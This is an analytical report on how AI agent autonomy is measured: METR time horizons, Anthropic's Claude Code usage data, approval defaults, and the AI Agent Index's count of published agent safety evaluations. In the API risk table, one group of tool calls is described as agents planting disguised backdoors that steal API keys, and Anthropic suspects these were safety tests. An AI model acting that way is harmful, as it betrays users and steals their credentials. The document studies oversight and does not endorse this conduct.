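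METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

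Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, since timing two experts on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled work. The models also did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the results good enough to use. Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar". There are only a few such tasks, so they give little idea of how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

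One reanalysis of METR's data suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is probably harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as they usually vary between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

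Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

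Performance on everyday work is considerably lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents in research. Citing it, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. Faisal reports Naam's time horizons at 80% success as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The extrapolations are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours respectively.

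This gap could exist even if METR timed its tasks correctly, because Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from a general index of AI capability, and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that the people it hires know little about the projects, so they probably take longer than an experienced employee would. Still, the gap is a good reason not to conclude from a week-long horizon that a company can leave an agent alone with a week of the company's work.

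### Why a long time horizon is not autonomy

METR says a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. How long an agent runs in real use before it stops is a separate quantity that depends partly on what its user asks for and allows.

METR's test also doesn't measure an agent's permissions. Every agent does the tasks without a user, in a scaffold that METR chooses to bring out its abilities, so the result would be the same whether the finished product asked for approval constantly or never. An agent's abilities and its permissions are easily confused. For example, an appendix to Cihon and colleagues' paper lists task lengths alongside other scales of autonomy, with tasks of a few minutes near the bottom and tasks of a week or a month at the top. On that scale,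 an agent built on GPT-6 Astra would be near or at the top even if its user had to approve every command.

A time horizon still matters for decisions about autonomy because it gives a rough idea of what an agent could accomplish if nobody stopped it. METR tends to prioritize measurements that help people assess the risks of autonomous AI. But someone still has to decide whether to let the agent work alone. ExxonMobil, for example, restricted capable agents to advice or supervised repairs.

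### One agent under all three methods

Suppose a company builds an agent on AutoGen to maintain its software. The agent can run any code, works in a container with a web browser, is limited to 50 rounds and keeps logs. After every step, it waits for the user's input. Code inspection gives it the highest autonomy rating for actions, the lowest for human involvement and middle ratings for the other attributes. Cihon and colleagues do not combine the attributes into one score, so the reviewer has to decide which matters most.

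In an assisted evaluation with T at 80%, the agent completes nothing alone, because it waits for a reply that never comes. With a user who approves its steps, it completes 90% of the tasks and gets an L4 rating. That is too high for its design, since an L4 agent asks only about blockers and consequential actions. Its model, meanwhile, has a time horizon of ten hours. The table compares this agent with two variants, again with invented figures:

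| Version | Human-in-the-loop rating | Assisted evaluation | Model's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lowest autonomy | L4: 0% alone, 90% with approvals | 10 hours |
| Same model, set never to ask | Highest autonomy | L5: 90% alone | 10 hours |
| Weaker model, still asks after every step | Lowest autonomy | L3: 0% alone, 60% with approvals, 85% with advice | 1 hour |

Changing one setting takes the agent from constant supervision to none without affecting its time horizon. Replacing the model cuts the time horizon by 90% and lowers the assisted rating, but doesn't change the code inspection result. If the user of the original version approves every step without reading it, the agent is in practice almost as unsupervised as the version that never asks for approval, but all three results stay the same.

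## Usage records: how much autonomy people give agents

Code inspection and task tests show what an agent could do without its user, but not what users allow in daily work, such as whether they approve each action or turn approval requests off. The developer's records can show some of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used millions of interactions to estimate how long Claude works alone, how people supervise it and how risky its actions are.

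Anthropic uses "autonomy" more loosely than Feng and colleagues do, to mean how independently an agent operates from human direction and oversight. This depends on the model, the product and the user, so the same coding agent can be more autonomous for one user than for another.

### Two sources of data

Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it can follow a session from start to finish and see how long the agent worked, when it asked a question and when the user stepped in. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering.

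The other source is the public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of agent. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and examined each one separately, with the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. Anthropic could not see what the agent did next, or whether a person later checked the result in the customer's own system. The sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as a coding agent that edits the same files repeatedly.

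Anthropic measured the length of turns directly. It had Claude read the records and label anything that required judgement, such as how complex a task was or whether a person was involved. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

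The figure then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from the holidays with narrower work tasks in place of hobby projects. Either explanation would mean that the figure can change without any change in the agent or in how much a given user trusts it.

Turn length is a weak proxy for autonomy for other reasons too. Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates Opus 4.6's output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating text, fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes without changing the work or the supervision. An agent that splits its work among several subagents also finishes sooner. A long turn, meanwhile, may consist mostly of waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code data by a company that sells engineering analytics,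 found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that just repeated a check every ten minutes.

The length of a turn also doesn't show what the agent had permission to do. An agent with full permissions can delete a database in ten seconds, while one that can only read files might spend an hour on a harmless summary.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

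The auto-approve setting lets an agent act without asking the user to confirm each action. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people may just have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

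The data also have a selection problem. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the beginning, so comparing people at different session counts cannot show how much the same people changed their habits.

Interruptions are also an imperfect sign that someone is watching for mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

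Claude Code also stops by itself, and it did so for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. These were the most common reasons for its stops:

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
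| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

About 23% of Claude's stops are to request credentials or approval, as an L4 agent would on Feng and colleagues' scale. Offering a choice of approaches is closer to L3. Claude's questions suggest that it has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments.

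On the API, people were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having a person involved, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

### Risk on the API

Claude scored every tool call in the API sample from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score rated how independently the agent appeared to be operating, with low scores for following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

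| Group of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most groups were low-risk, and few combined high risk with high autonomy. Anthropic believes that many of the worst-looking groups, including much of the apparent data theft, were safety tests. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. The scores had no fixed criteria for each number, so they are better for comparing actions than for deciding whether a 4 is acceptable. Claude also scored its own actions, so a blind spot that leads it to do something harmful could also lead it to rate the action as safe.

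Overall, 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic checked the labels and found that Claude had sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they did not, so the 73% is best treated as an upper limit.

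The 0.8% sounds reassuring, but it is a share of a very large number:

998,481 × 0.008 ≈ 7,990 irreversible actions in the sample alone

If a hypothetical API handled 100 million tool calls a day, 800,000 of them would be irreversible at the same 0.8% rate. If one in 1,000 of those were a mistake, agents would make 800 irreversible mistakes a day.

The percentage of tool calls that are irreversible can also understate how many agents take irreversible actions. If a coding agent makes 99 file edits and a customer service agent sends one email, only 1% of the calls are irreversible, but half the agents have taken an irreversible action. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's sample, so the understatement could be large.

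### Does the evidence show a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle significantly more autonomy than people let them exercise, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". This is partly because the longest turns grew steadily. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each release.

But users don't all change models on the same day, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which smooths out jumps. Jellyfish Research separated the data by model and found a less steady pattern in spring 2026. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For the newer Opus 4.7, it climbed above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90. It looks like people were trying out what the new model could do, so releases may matter more than Anthropic's curve suggests.

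Anthropic also cites its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A model that makes fewer mistakes would produce both changes even if the employees trusted it no more. In that case, the autonomy people used grew along with the model's capability, and the figures provide little evidence of how much was still unused.

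The comparison with METR's time horizon is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic compares Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with the longest Claude Code turns, which lasted about 42 minutes. But the horizon measures how long tasks take a person, while turn length measures how long the agent works. Anthropic rightly says in a footnote that it does not "attempt to reason across these metrics", yet in the main text it says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle.

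*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for an overhang. It compares how OpenAI's workers and outside customers used Codex, the company's coding agent. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6% of the OpenAI workers who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two thirds of the outside customers who used it never ran two at once. OpenAI's workers have no usage limits, know the models well and share advice about them, so most customers could probably delegate more than they do.

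Johnston and colleagues measured how much people delegated, not how often it went wrong, so their results don't show whether people could safely delegate more. A company that has a person approve every change to its customer database may be leaving some of the agent's ability unused for good reason. To test whether more delegation would be safe, a developer could randomly assign some users to longer unsupervised runs and compare both the finished work and the damage.

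### Whether the trends held through 2026

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, offer a check that doesn't depend on a developer's private records. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had chosen to publish their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Their figures for Claude Code can be set beside the other two sets:

| Source | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
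|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to early 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

In all three, most turns are short and a few are very long. Jellyfish Research's median is hard to compare with the others because its formula counts even the shortest turn as one minute. Jellyfish's data may also include runs that nobody was following, which could explain the longer tail.

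The rapid growth of late 2025 does not seem to have continued. Baumann and colleagues found that the median turn length was fairly stable and the tail went up and down. If the longest turns had kept doubling every three months, the 99.9th percentile would have reached about six hours by October 2026. The programmers they studied are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, so Anthropic's wider user base may have changed in ways these logs don't capture.

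Baumann and colleagues' findings from the logs conflict with Anthropic's on clarifying questions. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Part of the difference between the studies may come from their methods. Baumann and colleagues counted uses of a built-in tool for asking questions, while Anthropic had Claude identify the reasons for stopping, which included gathering test results. Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. Interruption rates therefore leave out a lot of supervision that happens after a turn ends.

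The size of the tasks people hand over has grown much faster than the length of turns. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at eight or more hours of work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Some of the increase may reflect heavier use, since someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a large one. The figures count requests whether or not Codex completed them.

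Total running time grew too. OpenAI workers at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work running per day, with several agents running at once, up nearly 88% since early April. The median worker had 2.5 hours. Measuring only the length of single turns would miss most of the growth in total running time.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took around ten actions per prompt. Users whom Claude rated as experts at the task handed over more work at a time, with about twelve actions per prompt compared with about five for novices.

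That study left out non-interactive use, in which a script starts the agent and nobody is in the conversation. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. The February figures for turn length and auto-approve also cover only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues excluded batch scripts from their running times. The biggest gap in the published records is therefore in the use that people supervise least.

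### When the default changes

Figures from after August 2026 are harder to compare with February's because Anthropic changed Claude Code's default that month. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, a separate automated classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

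The default settings now give the agent more autonomy than they did in February, so a rise after August in the share of sessions without manual approval will not be a sign of growing trust.

According to the announcement, 62% of users had already either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. When Claude Code did ask for permission, users agreed 97% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show whether they read the requests, since most were probably harmless.

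A survey suggests that averages like these hide large differences between people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work. The researchers had planned to use Feng and colleagues' five levels, but switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work because people in the pilot found the level descriptions hard to interpret. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work.

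In the same survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's account of active monitoring. But developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so they did not seem to compensate by checking the remaining requests more carefully. These answers are self-reported and may differ from logged behavior.

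### What only the developer can see

Outside researchers have only partial evidence. Baumann and colleagues relied on volunteers, Jellyfish Research on its customers, and Wu and colleagues on what people remembered. *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that little public data exists on how people deploy agents, so the institute analysed 177,436 published agent tools. These can show what agents are equipped to do, but not how often users let them do it unsupervised.

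Only the developer can see how its whole user base sets permissions and responds to the agent, so when Anthropic publishes these figures, it discloses safety information that no outside tester could measure. Such figures do not replace an agent-specific safety evaluation, because collecting them does not involve attacking the agent or checking whether its actions caused harm.

The developer also chooses what to measure and when to stop. Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that its models can handle more autonomy, and it used the February study to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action. Outside researchers can't rerun the analysis on the same data. Anthropic has taken a step towards changing this with a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, though they received only aggregate data.

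## Document review: how many agents have published safety evaluations

Outside researchers have little access to developers' usage records, but they can read what developers publish about an agent and check what is missing. Staufer and colleagues did this for the 2025 AI Agent Index and found that only 4 of the 13 agents at a frontier level of autonomy had a published agent-specific safety evaluation. They released the Index in February 2026 and presented a revised paper in June at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Their evidence strongly supports the conclusion that few developers publish such evaluations. The exact figure is less certain, because it is unclear which 13 agents it covers, and one of the four credited with an evaluation is not among the 30 agents in the Index.

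### How the researchers chose 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in their research modes, to find the most significant AI agents. This produced 95 candidates. The researchers compared the list with other directories of agents and asked two experts on the Chinese AI industry which agents might be missing. They then applied three sets of criteria.

The agency criteria included an autonomy level of at least L2 and the minimum requirements for tool use and generality described earlier. An agent met the impact criteria if it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if its developer belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. The practicality criteria required a public, general-purpose product that people could use without software engineering skills. These criteria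 excluded GitHub Copilot because it only does coding, but included Claude Code because it can do other kinds of work by writing code.

These criteria favour products from large companies, since a high valuation alone satisfies the impact test. They also exclude specialised agents, such as those for legal analysis, and agents that companies use only internally. A percentage from the Index therefore describes prominent general-purpose products and may not hold for agents as a whole.

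The final 30 agents consist of 12 chat applications with tools (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), 5 browser agents (such as Perplexity's Comet), and 13 enterprise platforms, which businesses use to set up agents that automate their work. Companies incorporated in the US developed 21, and Chinese companies developed 5. The 2024 edition covered 67 agents in less depth.

### How they filled in the entries

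Each agent has 45 fields, ranging from its price to its emergency stop, for a total of 1,350. Seven of the paper's authors filled them in, each taking particular fields instead of particular agents so that the same person would judge the same question across products. A second annotator then reviewed every entry. This review found discrepancies in 37 fields (2.7%), which the annotators settled by discussion. The rate is low, but it measures how often a reviewer objected to an existing entry, not how often two people working separately would have reached the same answer, which Cihon and colleagues measured with Fleiss' kappa.

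The researchers also had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence against each entry, and a person checked what it found. They used only public information available by 31 December 2025, including documentation, demos, research papers and company policies. Where they could, they opened accounts and explored the products' interfaces, but did not run experiments. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code.

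The researchers sent developers the draft entries on 12 December and invited corrections by 11 January. About 23% replied in some form, and only 4 of 30 made substantive comments. A lack of reply could mean that the entry was correct, or that the email never reached anyone who could check it.

Staufer and colleagues also told developers that "None found" referred only to public information, so a developer with extensive private tests had little reason to object. The lack of corrections therefore supports the count of published evaluations but provides no evidence about unpublished ones.

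### Autonomy ratings by type of agent

Staufer and colleagues summarised autonomy by type of product, and rated enterprise platforms twice, once for the stage at which a customer designs an agent and once for the agent that results. The table sets these summaries beside the ratings of individual products:

| Type of agent | Summary rating | Some individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | L1 to L3 | Claude Code L1 to L4; ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4; Perplexity L2, or L5 in its Deep Research mode |
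| Browser | L4 to L5 | Comet L4 to L5; ChatGPT Atlas L2 to L4 |
| Enterprise, during design | L1 to L2 | Salesforce L1; HubSpot Breeze L1 to L3 |
| Enterprise, once deployed | L3 to L5 | Salesforce L3; HubSpot Breeze L5 |

Chat agents generally rate lower because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next request. Browser agents tend to work through a whole task after a single request, with few opportunities for the user to step in.

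The summaries are a poor guide to particular products. Three of the chat agents in the table can operate above L3, and Atlas can operate well below L4 even though it is a browser agent. Much of the variation occurs within a single product. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent is most like a simple chatbot in plan mode, but it can plan and take several steps without the user's approval when auto-approve is on.

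Some ratings also rest on limited experience with the product. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry leaves open whether Comet is L4 or L5 because the annotators had not seen it ask for approval. A few sessions cannot settle this, since an L4 agent may not have met anything that would make it stop. Someone would have to deliberately test Comet with a blocker or a consequential step, and the Index did not include experiments of that kind.

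### HubSpot Breeze before and after deployment

Enterprise platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze need two ratings, one for creating an agent and one for the deployed agent. A business creates a Breeze agent by filling in a template, without writing code. A person makes most of the decisions at this stage, and Staufer and colleagues rate it L1 to L3. Once the agent is deployed, an event or a change in the company's data can start it automatically, and its rating rises to L5.

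Suppose a sales manager spends an afternoon setting up an agent to update a customer's record whenever a new message arrives. The agent might then run hundreds of times over the following months, while the manager is busy elsewhere or has left the company. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the role of whoever makes the initial request, but here the request comes from a change in a database, so there may be nobody in the user's role, even as an observer.

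HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but customers can change this when creating an agent. Agents with automatic triggers can then work in the background without approval. The annotators assessed the most capable agent that someone could readily set up on each platform, so the L5 rating reflects an option available to HubSpot customers and doesn't show how many use it.

Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze's limited reach as a natural sandbox, since its agents mostly work with a company's internal databases and customer records. This limits the harm to outsiders, but an agent could still overwrite thousands of customer records, which are among the things a business most needs to protect.

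Other platforms have the same split between design and deployment. The AI Agent Index rates *Zapier Agents* L1 to L3 at the design stage and notes, based on information from the company, that configured agents run autonomously in the background. Staufer and colleagues name six more platforms whose deployed agents can respond to events with no person involved while they run: Glean, Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

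### Approval, monitoring and stop controls

An agent's level is easier to interpret alongside the user's controls. Of the 30 agents, three command-line agents required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents had a mode for watching critical actions live. These counts are as of the end of 2025, and some are already out of date. In August 2026, for example, Claude Code stopped asking by default for approval of each action.

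Ten agents provided a detailed record of their actions and the model's visible reasoning. Another six summarized the reasoning but gave no detailed record of tool calls. A user who sees only a summary may learn that the agent "updated the contact list" without learning which contacts it deleted. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. Twelve agents either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

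Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop control: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A company might hesitate to do either if its other agents are handling orders.

A missing stop control is particularly serious at L5, where the user has no other way to intervene. Some agents may have a stop control that their documentation doesn't mention, but a customer who had to find it during an emergency would still have trouble stopping the agent.

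### What developers disclosed about safety

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Of the 240 entries in these fields across 30 agents, 135 (56%) contained no information.

| Type of agent | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
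| Enterprise | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat | 42 of 96 | 44% |

This total is a rough measure of transparency, because the eight fields differ in kind. One records capability benchmarks, which are not safety information. Another records known incidents, and an empty field there may just mean nothing has gone wrong. Manus, a chat agent, had information in only one safety field. That field was presumably its incident record, since Manus is among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. If so, its total would have been lower had nobody found a problem with it.

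Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. However, a field counts as filled whether it contains a brief mention of a test or a full set of results, and filled fields across the Index average only 14 words.

The separate counts are more informative than the total:

| Information published | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to report security flaws, in some cases for a reward | 18 |
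| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Some information about third-party testing | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Agent-specific system card, by the most generous count in the paper | 4 |

The bottom row includes one system that isn't on the list of 30. The figures for third-party testing are also not entirely clear. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 23 agents, which leaves seven, but they name only three with documented third-party testing: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. HubSpot Breeze could be one of the other four, since HubSpot reported a penetration test but not its results. Claude Code's absence from the three is harder to explain, because its entry cites a test of tool use with a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

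### Corrections since February

The Index's figures changed between its release and the June conference. In its February announcement, the University of Cambridge reported that 198 of the 1,350 fields were empty and that five agents had known incidents or security concerns. The conference paper gives 227 empty fields and eight agents with incidents.

A more important correction reversed the ranking of browser and enterprise agents. The February announcement put browser agents first for missing safety information, at 64%, just ahead of enterprise agents at 63%, but the two labels had been switched. An earlier version of the paper by Staufer and colleagues attributes 67 empty fields out of 104 to browser agents, yet the five browser agents, with eight safety fields each, have only 40 fields in total. It is therefore a mistake to cite browser agents as the least transparent group.

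The number of agents with an agent-specific evaluation did not change. It was four in both versions.

### Which 13 agents had a frontier level of autonomy?

The summary of findings on the AI Agent Index website names the four agents with a disclosed safety evaluation: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It doesn't list all 13 agents or give the level that counts as "frontier". These 13 agents cannot be the 13 enterprise platforms, because none of the four is in that group.

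The ratings give some clues about the threshold. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code both have L4 as their highest level. If they are among the 13, the threshold can't have been L5. It also can't have required an agent to operate at L4 all the time, since both can run at L2. The most natural rule that fits is a highest rating of at least L4, but at least 17 of the listed agents might meet it:

| Reason to think the agent reaches L4 | Agents |
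|---|---|
| Its own rating includes L4 or L5 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity, ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, HubSpot Breeze |
| The user has no means of involvement during a task | Browser Use |
| It belongs to a group rated L3 to L5 | Glean, Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Copilot Studio, n8n, AgentKit |
| It belongs to a group rated L4 to L5 | MobileAgent, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Opera Neon |
| The 4-of-13 finding includes it | Codex |

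Some of the 17 may not qualify, because not every agent spans its group's full range of levels. For example, one of the six enterprise platforms might reach only L3. Other agents on the list might qualify in some mode, as Perplexity does through Deep Research. The ratings in the table are therefore consistent with a total of 13, but they aren't enough to identify the 13 agents.

The categories are also inconsistent. Staufer and colleagues discuss Browser Use as one of two browser agents that work without user involvement, but their charts and the list on the AI Agent Index website place it among the enterprise platforms.

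The result depends on the threshold. If all 17 agents in the table counted, the three credited products among them would make up 18%, well below the headline 31%. If only agents that can reach L5 counted, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code would drop out, and Codex would be the only credited product on the list that could remain. HubSpot Breeze and Perplexity, which have no agent-specific evaluation, would also remain. Disclosure may therefore be even rarer among the agents that leave users with the least control.

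### Which evaluations count?

The number 4 is also questionable. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google's model for operating a computer's interface, is not one of the 30 products. Google's three entries are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise. The researchers may have credited the model's card to a Google product that uses it, but the website's summary doesn't identify one.

The paper also gives two different counts. In their findings, Staufer and colleagues write that four agents have agent-specific system cards. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they call it one of two systems with a *dedicated* agent-specific card, the other being Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The word "dedicated" may explain the difference, since a dedicated card is a document about the agent. They also count Claude Code, but its entry cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5.

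Whether that section should count is debatable. Under the annotation guide, tests of a foundation model alone are not agent evaluations "unless properly contextualized". A misuse test in which the model has tools is much closer to the real product than a test in a chat window. But Claude Code also has its own permissions, memory and sandbox, and its users can choose a model other than Opus 4.5. The tests of scaffolds and system prompts described earlier showed that differences like these can change the results considerably.

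The rate can be recalculated under several rules, keeping 13 as the total:

| What counts | Agents credited | Share of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Any public sign that someone tested the agent's safety or security | The original four, plus Atlas, Comet and HubSpot Breeze | 7 (54%) |
| The Index's published count | ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 4 (31%) |
| The same count, for listed products only | ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code | 3 (23%) |
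| A dedicated system card | ChatGPT Agent, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 (15%) |
| A dedicated system card for a listed product | ChatGPT Agent | 1 (8%) |

The top row assumes that Atlas, Comet and HubSpot Breeze are all among the 13. If Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was one of the 13, removing it would leave 12 agents, and the shares for listed products would be 25% and 8%.

Under the loosest rule, a developer gets credit for mentioning a test, as OpenAI did for Atlas. Staufer and colleagues' entry for Comet lists prompt injection as a risk that Perplexity evaluated, but gives "None found" for safety results, although Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection. A customer deciding whether to give either browser access to a work email account would learn that the developer had considered prompt injection, but not how well the agent resists it.

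Every rule in the table that requires more than a mention of testing gives a rate below one third, so the broad finding is robust even though the 4 and the 13 are both open to question. The best single figure for the listed products is probably 3 of 13, though Claude Code's evaluation is a section of its model's card.

### Divided responsibility for an agent

Staufer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to several organisations sharing control of a typical agent. One company trains the foundation model, another builds the agent around it, and a customer deploys the agent with its own data and tools. Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers run their own.

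In HubSpot Breeze, for example, OpenAI supplies the model but doesn't decide what a HubSpot agent can do with it. HubSpot controls the templates and the software that coordinates the agent's steps, while its customers decide what the agent is for and whether it needs approval. HubSpot may know only part of how they use it. The customer knows exactly which records are at stake but can't retrain the model or rewrite HubSpot's software. If the agent emails a confidential price list to the wrong person, each of the three could plausibly say that another was responsible for the test that would have caught the problem.

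By contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people deploy it, so it can test something close to the finished product. It has little control over the websites and outside tools that the agent uses, but it has far fewer gaps to fill than HubSpot does.

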